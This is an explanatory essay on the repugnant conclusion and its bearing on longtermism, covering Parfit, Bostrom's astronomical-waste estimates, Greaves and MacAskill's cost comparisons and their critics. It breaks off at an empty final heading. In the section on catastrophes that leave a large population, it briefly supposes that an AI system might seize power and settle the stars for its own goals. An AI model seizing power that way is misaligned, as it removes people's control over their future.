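# The repugnant conclusion in longtermism and effective altruism

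## The total view, the repugnant conclusion and Bostrom's argument from lost lives

The repugnant conclusion is a result in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. In its general form, it is the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named it in 1984, and most people who encounter it want to reject it. But it follows from a simple and in many ways attractive theory, the total view (or totalism), on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it.

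The total view also supports a well-known practical argument. If humanity survives, vastly more people could live in the future than have lived so far, and if value is a sum, nearly all of the value at stake today lies with them. This argument is one root of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes the further claim that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people make today. Longtermism has shaped effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion, and with it the total view, therefore has to ask how much of the case for longtermism still holds.

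### Ways of ranking populations

A population axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better when they differ in who exists and how many people exist. An outcome here is a whole history of the world, so the size of a population is the number of people who ever live. In *Population axiology*, Greaves lists some decisions that require such a theory, such as whether to have another child or how much to spend on keeping climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain. Ordinary ethics does not settle these cases. Raising total wellbeing and raising average wellbeing are equivalent unless the number of people changes.

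Write N for the number of people and Q for their average lifetime well-being. The total view is then

V = Q × N.

The survey article *Population Ethics* illustrates the total view with two populations, one of a hundred people at well-being 10 and one of two hundred at 5. On this view they are equally good, because each has a total well-being of 1,000. A life above zero is worth living for the person who lives it. Improving existing lives and adding new lives above zero therefore both make the world better, and a unit of well-being counts the same either way.

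On the average view, V equals Q, so population size makes no difference. Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views, on which each extra life adds less value than the last. The usual formula is V = Q × g(N), where g rises with N but flattens out towards a ceiling, so population size alone can add only a limited amount of value. On a critical-level view, an added life improves an outcome only if its well-being exceeds a fixed level α, which gives V = N × (Q − α). The total view is the special case where α is zero.

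Person-affecting views hold instead that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so failing to create someone harms nobody. They are based on the intuition of neutrality, the thought that making people happy is good, while making happy people is neither good nor bad in itself. Many people find this close to obvious, and the philosopher Jan Narveson made it a slogan in 1973.

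The idea that adding a person is neither good nor bad is hard to turn into a theory. Suppose it means that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as the world without her. Then adding her at well-being 5 leaves the world as good as before, and so does adding her at well-being 100. So the two additions are equally good, which is plainly false. Greaves credits this argument to John Broome and discusses the ways around it, which have their own problems. For example, if only people alive now count, then a future generation in bliss is as good an outcome as a future generation in hell.

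### Ten billion excellent lives

The total view leads to the repugnant conclusion by simple arithmetic. Let A be a population of 10 billion people, each with well-being 100, so its total is 10^10 × 100 = 10^12. Let Z be a population of N people, each with well-being 0.01, so its total is 0.01 × N. Z has the greater total when N exceeds 10^14, or 100 trillion people.

The particular numbers don't matter. However good the lives in A are, and however little above zero the lives in Z are, some finite number of Z-lives adds up to more. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared Z to a heap of milk bottles that each hold a single drop and together hold the most milk. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) wrote that such a life might contain no suffering, but nothing good beyond "muzak and potatoes".

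The impersonal alternatives to the total view rank A above Z. In the table, Z has 200 trillion people. The variable-value row uses g(N) = N × 10 billion / (N + 10 billion), which never reaches 10 billion, and the critical-level row sets α to 1. The choices of g and α are both arbitrary.

| View | Value of A | Value of Z | Better outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | Z |
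| Average | 100 | 0.01 | A |
| Variable-value | 500 billion | about 100 million | A |
| Critical-level | 990 billion | −198 trillion | A |

Person-affecting views do not fit in the table because their ranking of A and Z depends on whether the same people live in both. If the two populations share no members, the existence of Z is worse for nobody. Parfit pointed out that a narrow person-affecting principle then gives no ground for ranking Z below A, and accepting this means accepting part of the repugnant conclusion.

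Parfit thought the repugnant conclusion matters even if nobody will ever have to choose between A and Z. He imagined someone who believes that only the prevention of suffering matters, which implies that painlessly destroying all life on Earth would be best. Parfit argued that this view can't be defended by saying that nobody could do this, because the person who holds it should still regret that nobody can, and if that regret seems mad, the view is mad too.

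That makes the total view look bad, but the rival views that rank A above Z have implausible implications too. Take the average view, and start with 100 people at well-being 100. Adding one person at −10, a life worse than nothing, lowers the average to about 98.9. Adding a hundred people at 50, all with good lives, lowers it to 75. The average view therefore implies that adding the one miserable person is better than adding the hundred people with good lives. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and as Greaves explains, the standard variable-value and critical-level views also lead to it.

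Proofs also show that no axiology can meet every condition on certain short lists of plausible conditions that include avoiding the repugnant conclusion or a close relative of it. Parfit's own mere addition argument reaches the repugnant conclusion without assuming the total view. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, even argue that no plausible axiology avoids it, including those reputed to do so.

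Parfit rejected the total view, writing of Z, "I find this conclusion very hard to accept." But he did not infer that the size of the human future matters little. Near the end of the same book, he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater. His reason is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

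Parfit noted that two very different groups could agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the lost happiness. Others see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care about science, art and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements would come in future centuries. Someone who rejects the total view can still appeal to these achievements, and this argument does not depend on counting future people. In 1984, Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory on which the loss of future lives counts heavily and Z is still worse than A. He called this missing theory Theory X.

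### Bostrom's estimate of the lives at stake

Parfit described the possible future only as long. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, tried to say how many people could live in it. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asks what humanity loses for each year that it puts off settling the reachable universe, where stars are now shining on empty space. He mentions an earlier estimate, from considerations about entropy, of at least 10^46 lives lost per century. He finds it unsuitable as a lower bound, since no known technology comes near using energy that efficiently, and builds his own figure from parts:

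- The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars.
- With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer could draw enough power from one star to perform 10^42 operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and simulating a convincing environment for it adds little.

Multiplying the first two figures gives 10^55 operations per second, and dividing by the third gives 10^38 simulated minds running at once. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay loses about 10^38 lives, which Bostrom also expresses as about 10^29 lives per second.

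Some people will doubt that a simulated mind is a person, or that anyone could build one, so Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans. If an average star could support 10^10 of them, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and each second of delay would mean losing more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives. He does not care much about the exact figures, because even this smaller estimate is so large.

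To conclude that losing these lives means losing value, Bostrom needs two more assumptions. The first is that the lives would be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption because most people think present lives are. The second is that well-being doesn't count for less merely because it comes later, though he allows that some discounting wouldn't undermine his argument. Parfit had already argued against discounting for time alone because, at five percent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

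The number of future lives depends on whether colonisation happens at all, as well as on how soon. If bringing it forward by one second adds 10^29 lives, faster technological progress seems to outweigh almost any good cause except reducing existential risk. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. He holds that cutting this risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

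He does not spell out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let p be the probability that colonisation succeeds, T the number of years the settled region would then last, and v the value it would produce per year. The expected value is p × v × T. Now suppose that some precaution costs d years of delay and raises p by 0.01. The expected value becomes (p + 0.01) × v × (T − d), and this is an improvement whenever

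d < 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01).

Since p + 0.01 cannot be more than 1, any delay of up to 0.01 × T is worth accepting. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if T is only one billion years, 0.01 × T is 10 million years.

Because v cancels out, the choice between speed and safety would be the same with 10^38 minds or with 10^23 humans. The choice depends on timescales, since the future could last for billions of years while human decisions shift its start by years or decades. The enormous headcounts matter for a different comparison, because they make both speed and safety far more important than anything else a philanthropist might do.

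The formula also shows that Bostrom slightly overstates his case when he says that even the slightest effect on the probability of colonisation outweighs any effect on its timing. If success is likely anyway and T is a billion years, a one-in-a-billion improvement in the odds is worth about one year of delay. But a precaution that improves the odds by one in a million is worth about a thousand years of delay, which is enough to support his maxim for utilitarians, "Minimize existential risk!"

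### The same question for people alive now

Bostrom then drops the total view and considers a person-affecting utilitarian, whose obligations are primarily to people who exist now or who will come to exist. In practice this narrows to people alive now, because any action big enough to matter to the far future also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg. Different people then come to exist, and hardly anyone in the future is better or worse off because of the action.

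Extinction is then bad because it cuts living people's lives short. Bostrom puts the loss at about 40 years each for the six billion people of 2003, or 240 billion years of life. That is a catastrophe, but he considers it comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk becomes one very important cause among several. On the total view, however, even with the biological estimate, one second of delay loses more than a thousand times as many lives as there were people on Earth.

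Speed becomes relevant again, however, because some people alive today might live to enjoy the technology, through a breakthrough against ageing or a sudden acceleration of technical progress. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below one percent. How much they would gain is unclear. Extra wealth does little for people who are already comfortable (he mentions Bill Gates), but much longer lives and greater mental powers might do much more. If the gain is astronomical, even a small chance of it matters a great deal.

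Extinction would destroy that chance, so safety matters more than one would judge from the 40 years alone. But dying of old age before the technology arrives would destroy it too. A total utilitarian can accept a delay of ten million years for a safer start, because other people will enjoy the result. Someone who cares only about people now living has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that those people will die if the delay is long.

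Bostrom has since worked out this side of the question in detail for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. When waiting makes the launch safer, his models mostly favour delays of months or a few years. He leaves for future work the impersonal standpoint, from which he had argued in 2003 for putting safety first.

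### Worthwhile lives and barely tolerable ones

Bostrom compares a universe with many worthwhile lives to a universe with none. He doesn't propose creating Z across the supercluster, and he never trades excellent lives for a greater number of drab ones.

A believer in the total view would also not ordinarily make that trade when resources are limited, for a reason Parfit gave in a note. A person uses a good deal of food, shelter and other resources just to reach the point where life is worth living, and these resources add nothing to total well-being. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 units of resources, each person needs 10 units to reach a well-being of zero, and well-being is 10 times the square root of the number of units beyond that. If the resources are spread very thinly, at 10.01 units each, about 100 people have a well-being of 1, for a total of about 100. At 20 units each,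 50 people have about 31.6, for a total of about 1,580. At 110 units each, there are only nine people, and the total falls to 900. The total is highest with a moderate number of people who have decent lives.

This is some comfort, but if creating lives slightly above zero ever took far fewer resources than making a life go well, the same calculation could favour creating a vast number of them. Bostrom's argument doesn't rule this out. He requires only that the future lives be worth living, and with 10^38 of them per century, his reasoning would still hold if each were barely worth living.

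Bostrom's argument and the repugnant conclusion share the premise that added lives keep adding value, however many there are already. Z is better than A because the trillionth drab life counts for as much as the first, and colonisation is worth so much because the same is true of the 10^38th good life. Bostrom knew how much his argument depends on this premise. He first requires that one person's welfare not count for less because many other happy people exist, then relaxes the requirement. He allows that some components of the good, such as diversity, may have diminishing returns, as long as some significant component does not.

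If every component has a ceiling, the number of people matters much less. If 100 billion people have already lived, their population factor in the table's variable-value formula is about 9.1 billion, and the ceiling is 10 billion. Another 10^38 people at the same average well-being would raise the value of the world by at most a tenth, whereas on the total view they would multiply it by 10^27. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* notes that additive axiologies such as the total view tend to support prioritizing humanity's long-term survival far above the interests of the present generation, while non-additive ones need not. On the capped formula, the future could still be worth a great deal, but mainly by being better than the past, because extra people add so little value.

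## Strong longtermism and how far it depends on the total view

Bostrom compared speed with safety but did not ask what either would cost. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare how much good a society does by spending a sum of money on people in need today with how much it does by spending the same sum on protecting the far future. They argue that their conclusion, strong longtermism, largely holds even if the total view is false. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

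"The Case for Strong Longtermism" mainly defends a claim about value: in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits then than in the near future. The far future starts about a century from now. The decisions are how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. To put numbers on the claim, the paper provisionally assumes that the total view is true and that the value of an option is its expected value, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities.

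### What $100 buys

As their benchmark for near-future benefits, they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000 in malarial regions, or 0.025 lives per $100. They think it would be hard to find a better option backed by rigorous evidence.

For the far future, they multiply the expected number of future beings by the amount that $100 takes off the risk of losing them. They try three numbers of future beings:

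- 10^14, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years with 10 billion lives per century.
- 10^18, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system, where 10^27 people could live over the whole period.
- 10^24, their main estimate. They think any reasonable figure is higher still, because the largest scenarios dominate the average. Even a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives.

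"The Case for Strong Longtermism" estimates how much asteroid detection would reduce the risk of human extinction. An asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide has about a 1 in 150 million chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. The paper assumes that such an impact has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids of that size would cost at most $1.2 billion. Multiplying these three figures and dividing by the cost gives a reduction in extinction risk of about 3 × 10^−19 per $100 spent.

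Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1 in 22,000 risk that a pandemic causes extinction this century, and that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by a hundredth. For AI, they assume a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes.

| $100 spent on | Reduction in risk | Lives, if 10^24 to come | Lives, if 10^18 | Lives, if 10^14 |
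| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bednets | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 3 × 10^−19 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 2 × 10^−16 | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 10^−12 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, asteroid detection does far worse than bednets, pandemic work does slightly worse, and AI safety does 4,000 times better. AI safety would do better than bednets even if only 25 billion future lives were at stake.

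AI safety has the highest estimated benefit but the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI. Their 0.1 percent risk is a deliberately low reading of expert opinion, which they put at 1 to 10 percent, and the effect of $1 billion is their own estimate. They calculate that, even on the lowest estimate, someone would prefer bednets if they thought the risk was 0.001 percent and $1 billion would remove only 0.001 percent of it, because AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They consider those numbers unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree.

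They also say their argument depends crucially on this work being neglected. When they wrote, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Their estimate may therefore not apply to a better-funded field.

### Extinction, if creating happy people is neutral

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may need a controversial axiology such as the total view. In their calculation, extinction is so much worse than other disasters because 10^14 or more people would never exist. If the intuition of neutrality is right, the absence of happy people makes the world no worse, and nearly all the calculated benefits of asteroid and pandemic work disappear.

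In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Plant (2023) challenges the book's comparison between distance in time and distance in space. MacAskill argues that people matter even if they live thousands of miles away, so they also matter if they live thousands of years from now. Plant replies that a stranger on the other side of the world exists whatever anyone does, while most people of the far future are hypothetical, because their existence depends on present actions. He finds it far less clear that someone can benefit or harm a person who might never exist. Longtermists therefore need the premise that "hypothetical people count", which Plant expects readers to accept less readily than "future people count".

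Under neutrality, the harm to people alive when disaster strikes still counts, and Bostrom had measured it in years of life. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* suggests that this harm alone could make even a fairly small reduction in the risk cost-effective. The figures in the table allow a rough check. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, AI safety saves 0.008 lives per $100, about a third as many as bednets. If the risk is 5 percent, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite, the figure rises to 0.4, far more than bednets save. Spending $100 on preventing extinction by pandemic saves less than two millionths of a life, though this leaves out the much likelier pandemics that would kill fewer people.

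A benefit to people alive today is not an argument for longtermism. Plant makes the related point that people already have reasons to care about MacAskill's priorities, such as advanced AI, pandemics and war, and that longtermism is neither necessary nor sufficient for putting them first.

One weakness of the neutrality objection is that neutrality is hard to state consistently. Broome's argument rules out the reading on which an extra happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. On a more plausible version, the worlds with and without the extra person are not comparable, so neither is better and they are not equally good. Building on Broome, Mogensen (2023) works out what this version implies in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

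| Outcome | Afryea's well-being | Beom-seok's well-being |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 5 | does not exist |
| Added | 5 | 1 |
| Levelled | 4 | 4 |
| Improved | 6 | 1 |
| Equal | 5 | 5 |

Levelled is better than Added, because the same two people share a larger total equally. By neutrality, Added is not worse than Alone. So Levelled is not worse than Alone, even though Afryea is one unit worse off and the only other change is an addition that is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it can cancel out bad things.

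Neutrality can also cancel out good things. Equal is not better than Alone, again by neutrality, and Equal is better than Improved. So Improved is not better than Alone, even though Afryea has gained a unit.

Many people hold the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding miserable lives makes the world worse but adding happy lives does not make it better. Critics have said that this view favours extinction, since any long future will contain some miserable lives and the happy ones will add no value. Mogensen replies that this argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral is bad overall, and that people who think adding happy lives is neutral have good reason to reject that assumption.

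The same greed is also a problem for people who reject the total view but still want humanity to survive for the sake of science, art and justice. The neutral lives that come with those achievements could cancel the achievements' value. If Afryea stands for everyone alive today, even the claim that rescuing them is better than extinction may not hold, because the rescue would lead to later generations whose neutral lives could cancel its value.

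*Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022) points out that, on the total view, enough extra good lives in the future can outweigh any deterioration in present lives. Neutrality denies this, but it allows the extra lives to offset the deterioration, so that the result is not worse overall. Someone who adopted neutrality to protect present people from open-ended sacrifice therefore gets less protection than they wanted. But if the two options are not comparable, the ranking of outcomes does not favour the sacrifice, whereas the total view ranks it as better. Strong longtermism needs the far-future option to be better, and greedy neutrality does not imply this when the option is preventing extinction.

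Steele thinks the best way to resist longtermist demands is to dispute their empirical assumptions. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, reaches a similar view from a set of impossibility results. Anyone who wants to reject longtermism regardless of the empirical facts must give up other plausible principles, and Wilkinson suspects that giving them up is worse than accepting longtermism.

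### Catastrophes that leave a large population

Greaves and MacAskill's main answer to the charge that their argument depends on the total view is that some AI catastrophes would still leave the future populated. An AI system far more capable than people might seize power and settle the stars in pursuit of its own goals, using a huge workforce of other AIs, which might be conscious. Or a dictator might use such a system to dominate the world, then hand control to a successor with the same goals. In such cases, they write, "there will be a large population in the future either way". The case for AI safety and policy work then rests on how well those beings live, so it doesn't require the view that adding happy people is good. People who expect the future to contain more bad than good can also accept this argument, since they too can want to improve a civilisation that will exist anyway.

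However, Greaves and MacAskill computed the figure of 100 lives per $100 on the total view, not from this argument. They considered catastrophes as bad as extinction or worse, and counted preventing such a catastrophe as saving every future life. If an AI system kills everyone and replaces them with machines that feel nothing, the result is extinction, and the neutrality objection applies in full.

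The estimated benefit of safety work could be much smaller, though, and still exceed that of bednets. Suppose that only one catastrophe in a hundred leaves the full 10^14 beings, and that in each of these catastrophes every being loses a tenth of the value of a life. The benefit drops from 100 to 0.1 lives per $100, which is still four times as much as bednets provide. So using the total view in the calculation is not, by itself, a serious problem. The estimates of how much safety work reduces the risk are a much weaker part of the calculation.

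A deeper difficulty is that the good future and the bad future would contain different people. Plant argues that if a policy leads to Bob existing instead of Angela, it is better for neither of them, because existing is never better for a person than not existing. According to Plant, this non-identity problem seems to show that "we cannot make the lives of future people go better".

Narrow person-affecting views refuse to compare outcomes with different populations. On these views, even an AI policy that makes the far future much happier does not make it better. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss them in a footnote as implausible for this reason. Anyone who holds such a view will find this dismissal too quick, but a simple case shows the view's drawbacks.

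Suppose a government buries toxic waste carelessly, and this changes who is born over the following centuries. Everyone born later has a painful illness but a life still worth living. On a narrow view, this outcome is not worse than one in which different people live in good health.

Someone with a narrow view could add the procreation asymmetry, on which lives not worth living make an outcome worse no matter who lives them. They could then condemn an AI dictatorship that fills the galaxy with miserable lives, but they still could not object to one that fills it with drab, tolerable lives when there could have been excellent ones.

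Wide person-affecting views avoid this by matching the people in one outcome with people in the other and comparing each pair, so a happier Bob in Angela's place counts as an improvement. When one population is larger, these views typically match the smaller one to part of the larger one. Greaves and MacAskill expect them to agree broadly with the total view about AI catastrophes. Their reply therefore works for anyone who grants that a happier population is better than a different, less happy one of about the same size. This premise is much weaker than the total view and does not lead to the repugnant conclusion, which depends on trading quality of life for number of people.

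### Average and variable-value views with a large background

Average and variable-value views allow comparisons between different people, but they seem to give little weight to the size of the future population. Tarsney and Thomas show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that these views give it more weight when there is a large enough background population, meaning lives that present choices don't affect. This could include past people and animals, and any life on distant planets.

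The reason is visible in the formula for an average. If N background lives have average well-being Q, adding n lives at well-being w changes the average by

n × (w − Q) / (N + n).

When the number of added lives, n, is much smaller than the number of background lives, N, the denominator of the average hardly changes. Each added life at welfare w therefore changes the average by about (w − Q) / N, where Q is the background average. The average view then ranks additions approximately as a critical-level view with its level set at Q would. For example, with a trillion background lives at an average of 1, adding 10 billion lives at 5 raises the average by about 0.040, and adding 20 billion raises it by about 0.078, nearly twice as much. The variable-value formula behaves similarly because, with so many lives already counted, its population factor is almost at its maximum.

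How much this helps longtermists depends on the size and average well-being of the background population. Adding 10^14 lives to that trillion would bring the average close to 5, and further lives at 5 would then add almost nothing. The roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far are too few for the value of future lives to be additive, even on the lowest estimate of their number, so the result holds only if animals or distant life also count. If the background average is close to zero, a long future of good lives is very valuable. If it is higher than the well-being of future people, their existence lowers the average and extinction counts as an improvement.

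### Objections that leave the total view alone

One can also accept the total view and still doubt that preventing extinction deserves special priority. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use standard population models to test the usual argument for that priority. They divide the percentage of future lives lost to a disaster by the percentage of current lives lost, and use this ratio as a rough guide to the value of preventing the disaster. The ratio is 1 for extinction, and for a disaster that kills 10 percent of people it is below 1 only if the population later partly catches up to the size it would otherwise have reached.

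A population may not recover after a disaster. Alexandrie's summary of the published chapter, in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), covers three models of fertility. If a disaster kills people but leaves everything else intact, only the Malthusian model, in which scarce resources limit population, clearly predicts recovery. If it destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the models does, because the survivors are about as rich per person as before and have no economic reason to have more children.

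The total view supports Parfit's ranking of the two wars only when combined with an assumption about recovery. If the survivors of the first war rebuild, going from 99 percent dead to 100 percent dead eliminates nearly the whole future, as he thought. But if the population stayed 99 percent smaller for good, the first war would have prevented 99 percent of future lives, and on the total view, the bigger difference would be between peace and that war.

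Other critics accept that protecting the far future does the most good but deny that people ought to do it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that any plausible moral theory will require it when so much is at stake. Mogensen examines this inference in light of the non-identity problem in *Staking Our Future*. Heikkinen and Curran object to adding up small claims across many people, Heikkinen in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (2022) and Curran in *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025). Curran sets non-identity aside and assumes that future people have the same kind of claim to help as people alive now.

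In Curran's example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. The country faces a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster that would kill everyone in it. The research would halve that risk, which saves 50 lives in expectation. But each person in the country gains only a 1 in 2 million better chance of survival, while each patient gains almost a whole life. If tiny claims cannot together outweigh large ones, Arthur must fund the treatment.

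A natural reply is that Arthur should compare the expected number of deaths, whoever the victims turn out to be, and 50 is worse than ten. Curran answers that nobody expects 50 people to die, because the risks are linked. Either the whole country dies or nobody does, and Arthur can be almost certain that no one else will die if he treats the patients. Curran also gives the example of a man who sees a child choking across a road. He would be wrong to refuse to cross because of a tiny risk that he will die, which suggests that a tiny risk to one person does not compete with a near-certain death.

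The problem is that the number of people at risk then makes no difference. If the country had 10^14 inhabitants, the lowest estimate of the number of future people, the research would save 50 million lives in expectation. But each inhabitant's claim would be as weak as before, so Arthur would still have to treat the ten patients.

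## Why MacAskill accepted the repugnant conclusion, and the alternative he proposed in 2026

Greaves and MacAskill assumed the total view only provisionally. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers, MacAskill defended the total view, which implies the repugnant conclusion. Chapter 8 presents Parfit's mere addition argument for the repugnant conclusion, and MacAskill says he is inclined to accept that conclusion.

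### From 10 billion people to 100 trillion

If 10 billion people at well-being 100 all rise to 101, and 90 billion people are added at well-being 1 who take nothing from anyone, then everyone who was there before is better off and the newcomers have lives just worth living. It is hard to see how this could make the world worse.

Now put all 100 billion people at 12. The original 10 billion lose 89 units each, or 890 billion in all, while the others gain 11 each, or 990 billion. The total rises from 1.1 to 1.2 trillion and the inequality disappears, so this looks like an improvement too. But then 100 billion people at 12 are better than 10 billion at 100. The same two steps work again from there:

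| Round | Starting population | Raised to | People added | Result after equalising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 billion at 100 | 101 | 90 billion at 1 | 100 billion at 12 |
| 2 | 100 billion at 12 | 12.1 | 900 billion at 0.1 | 1 trillion at 1.4 |
| 3 | 1 trillion at 1.4 | 1.41 | 9 trillion at 0.01 | 10 trillion at 0.16 |
| 4 | 10 trillion at 0.16 | 0.161 | 90 trillion at 0.001 | 100 trillion at 0.018 |

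Further rounds bring well-being as close to zero as one likes. The argument needs three premises. Dominance addition holds that an outcome doesn't get worse if everyone in it becomes better off and some people with lives worth living join them. Non-anti-egalitarianism holds that, of two outcomes with the same people, the one with higher average well-being and a more equal distribution is better. Transitivity holds that if C is better than B and B is at least as good as A, then C is better than A. Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion has to reject at least one of these premises.

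MacAskill endorsed the repugnant conclusion cautiously. In a passage that the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel quotes in *We owe the future, but why?* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2022), MacAskill writes that "we are left with a paradox", calls accepting the conclusion "one option", and adds, "This is the view that I incline towards." He also thinks nobody should be extremely confident in any view in population ethics, so the view he finally works with has a low but positive critical level.

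### What 29 signatories agreed on

MacAskill also says in the book that he signed a public statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, by Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021). Its 29 signatories include Greaves, Broome, Tarsney and Toby Ord, who wrote the longtermist book *The Precipice*. Most are academics, but two then worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, and one at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded.

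"What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?" states that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that the theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. It also says that the clash between plausible principles is not a reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. It neither endorses nor opposes the conclusion or total utilitarianism, and it leaves open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. Someone could sign the statement and still reject total utilitarianism partly because it implies the repugnant conclusion.

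The signatories agree for different reasons. Some distrust the intuition against Z because people can't picture very large numbers, or because people imagine being in one of the two populations and prefer the happier one. Others think no real decision will ever involve a choice like that between A and Z. Zuber and colleagues also note that Parfit, late in his career, called some of his earlier reasoning on the subject a "mistake", since one can't reject a strong argument merely by calling its conclusion implausible.

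Plant worries that citing the statement in a popular book suggests that philosophers have grudgingly agreed on the total view, which many of them still reject outright. The statement itself does not support that reading.

### Refusing the argument

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2022), Scott Alexander gives a version of the argument that starts with 5 billion people at a wellbeing level of 100, adds another 5 billion at 80, and then puts all 10 billion at 95. He would rather refuse the first step and keep the original 5 billion, even if he can't find axioms that justify it.

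In Alexander's version, the original people lose nothing by refusing the first step because they gain nothing from it, whereas in the version with 10 billion people, each of them would give up a unit of well-being by refusing. Refusing might still be sensible for someone who expects to face the second choice later. But the argument is about which outcomes are better, and whether the world with the extra people is worse than the original doesn't depend on what happens next.

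In a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defended the equalising step. He thinks few people would swap a world of 10 billion people at 95 for one with half of them at 100 and half at 80. But he changed his answer on the addition step. He had suggested that creating people with good but below-average lives is neutral to slightly bad. A commenter replied that this view leads to the sadistic conclusion, and that if everyone followed it humanity would die out, because somebody is always below average. Alexander then settled on the view that morality forbids creating lives below zero and does not apply to creating lives above it. This is close to the intuition of neutrality and shares the difficulties that Broome and Mogensen found in it.

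But Alexander's main point is that he is surer the conclusion is bad than he is that every step is valid, and he admits he doesn't know which step to reject. How bad the conclusion is depends partly on what a life just above zero is like. From surveys MacAskill cites, Alexander estimates that about a tenth of people today have lives below zero. By a rough analogy with income, someone in Z would then be like an American earning about $15,000 a year, which is much better than most readers of Parfit probably imagine. The surveys are weak evidence, though, and Alexander says his objection doesn't depend on the exact level. He objects to holding down everyone's standard of living forever so that there can be more people.

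MacAskill calls the premises "close to indisputable". Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Ethics in Progress*, replies that their plausibility is what makes the argument a paradox and is no reason to accept the conclusion. Hyde is right that plausible premises don't settle the matter, but they do give some support to the conclusion. If someone is 95 percent sure of each of the three premises, the chance that at least one is false is at most 15 percent, so they should be at least 85 percent sure of the conclusion. If they can't believe that, they have to become less sure of a premise, and the paradox doesn't show which one. MacAskill and Alexander resolve this conflict by giving up different things.

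Hyde also mistakenly sees an applied version of the repugnant conclusion in MacAskill's claim that a civilisation that lasts twice as long or is twice as large is twice as good. The claim is about different numbers of lives of the same quality, so it does not trade quality for quantity. A critical-level view supports it too, as long as the lives are above the critical level.

Hoel objects to the picture of value behind such trades. He says utilitarians treat good and evil as mounds of dirt, so that enough stubbed toes add up to a holocaust. He thinks some differences are of kind, and no number can make up for them. If so, non-anti-egalitarianism fails somewhere in the table, at the point where equalising destroys something, such as great art, that no quantity of small gains can replace. But the steps can be made as gentle as Alexander's, where the better-off half lose 5 units and the other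 half gain 15, and at some step the smaller loss would still have to outweigh the larger gain, however many people were involved. Hoel doesn't offer a boundary in The Intrinsic Perspective, and would probably say that asking for one repeats the utilitarians' error, but without one it is hard to know which of these trades he would refuse.

### A world of copies

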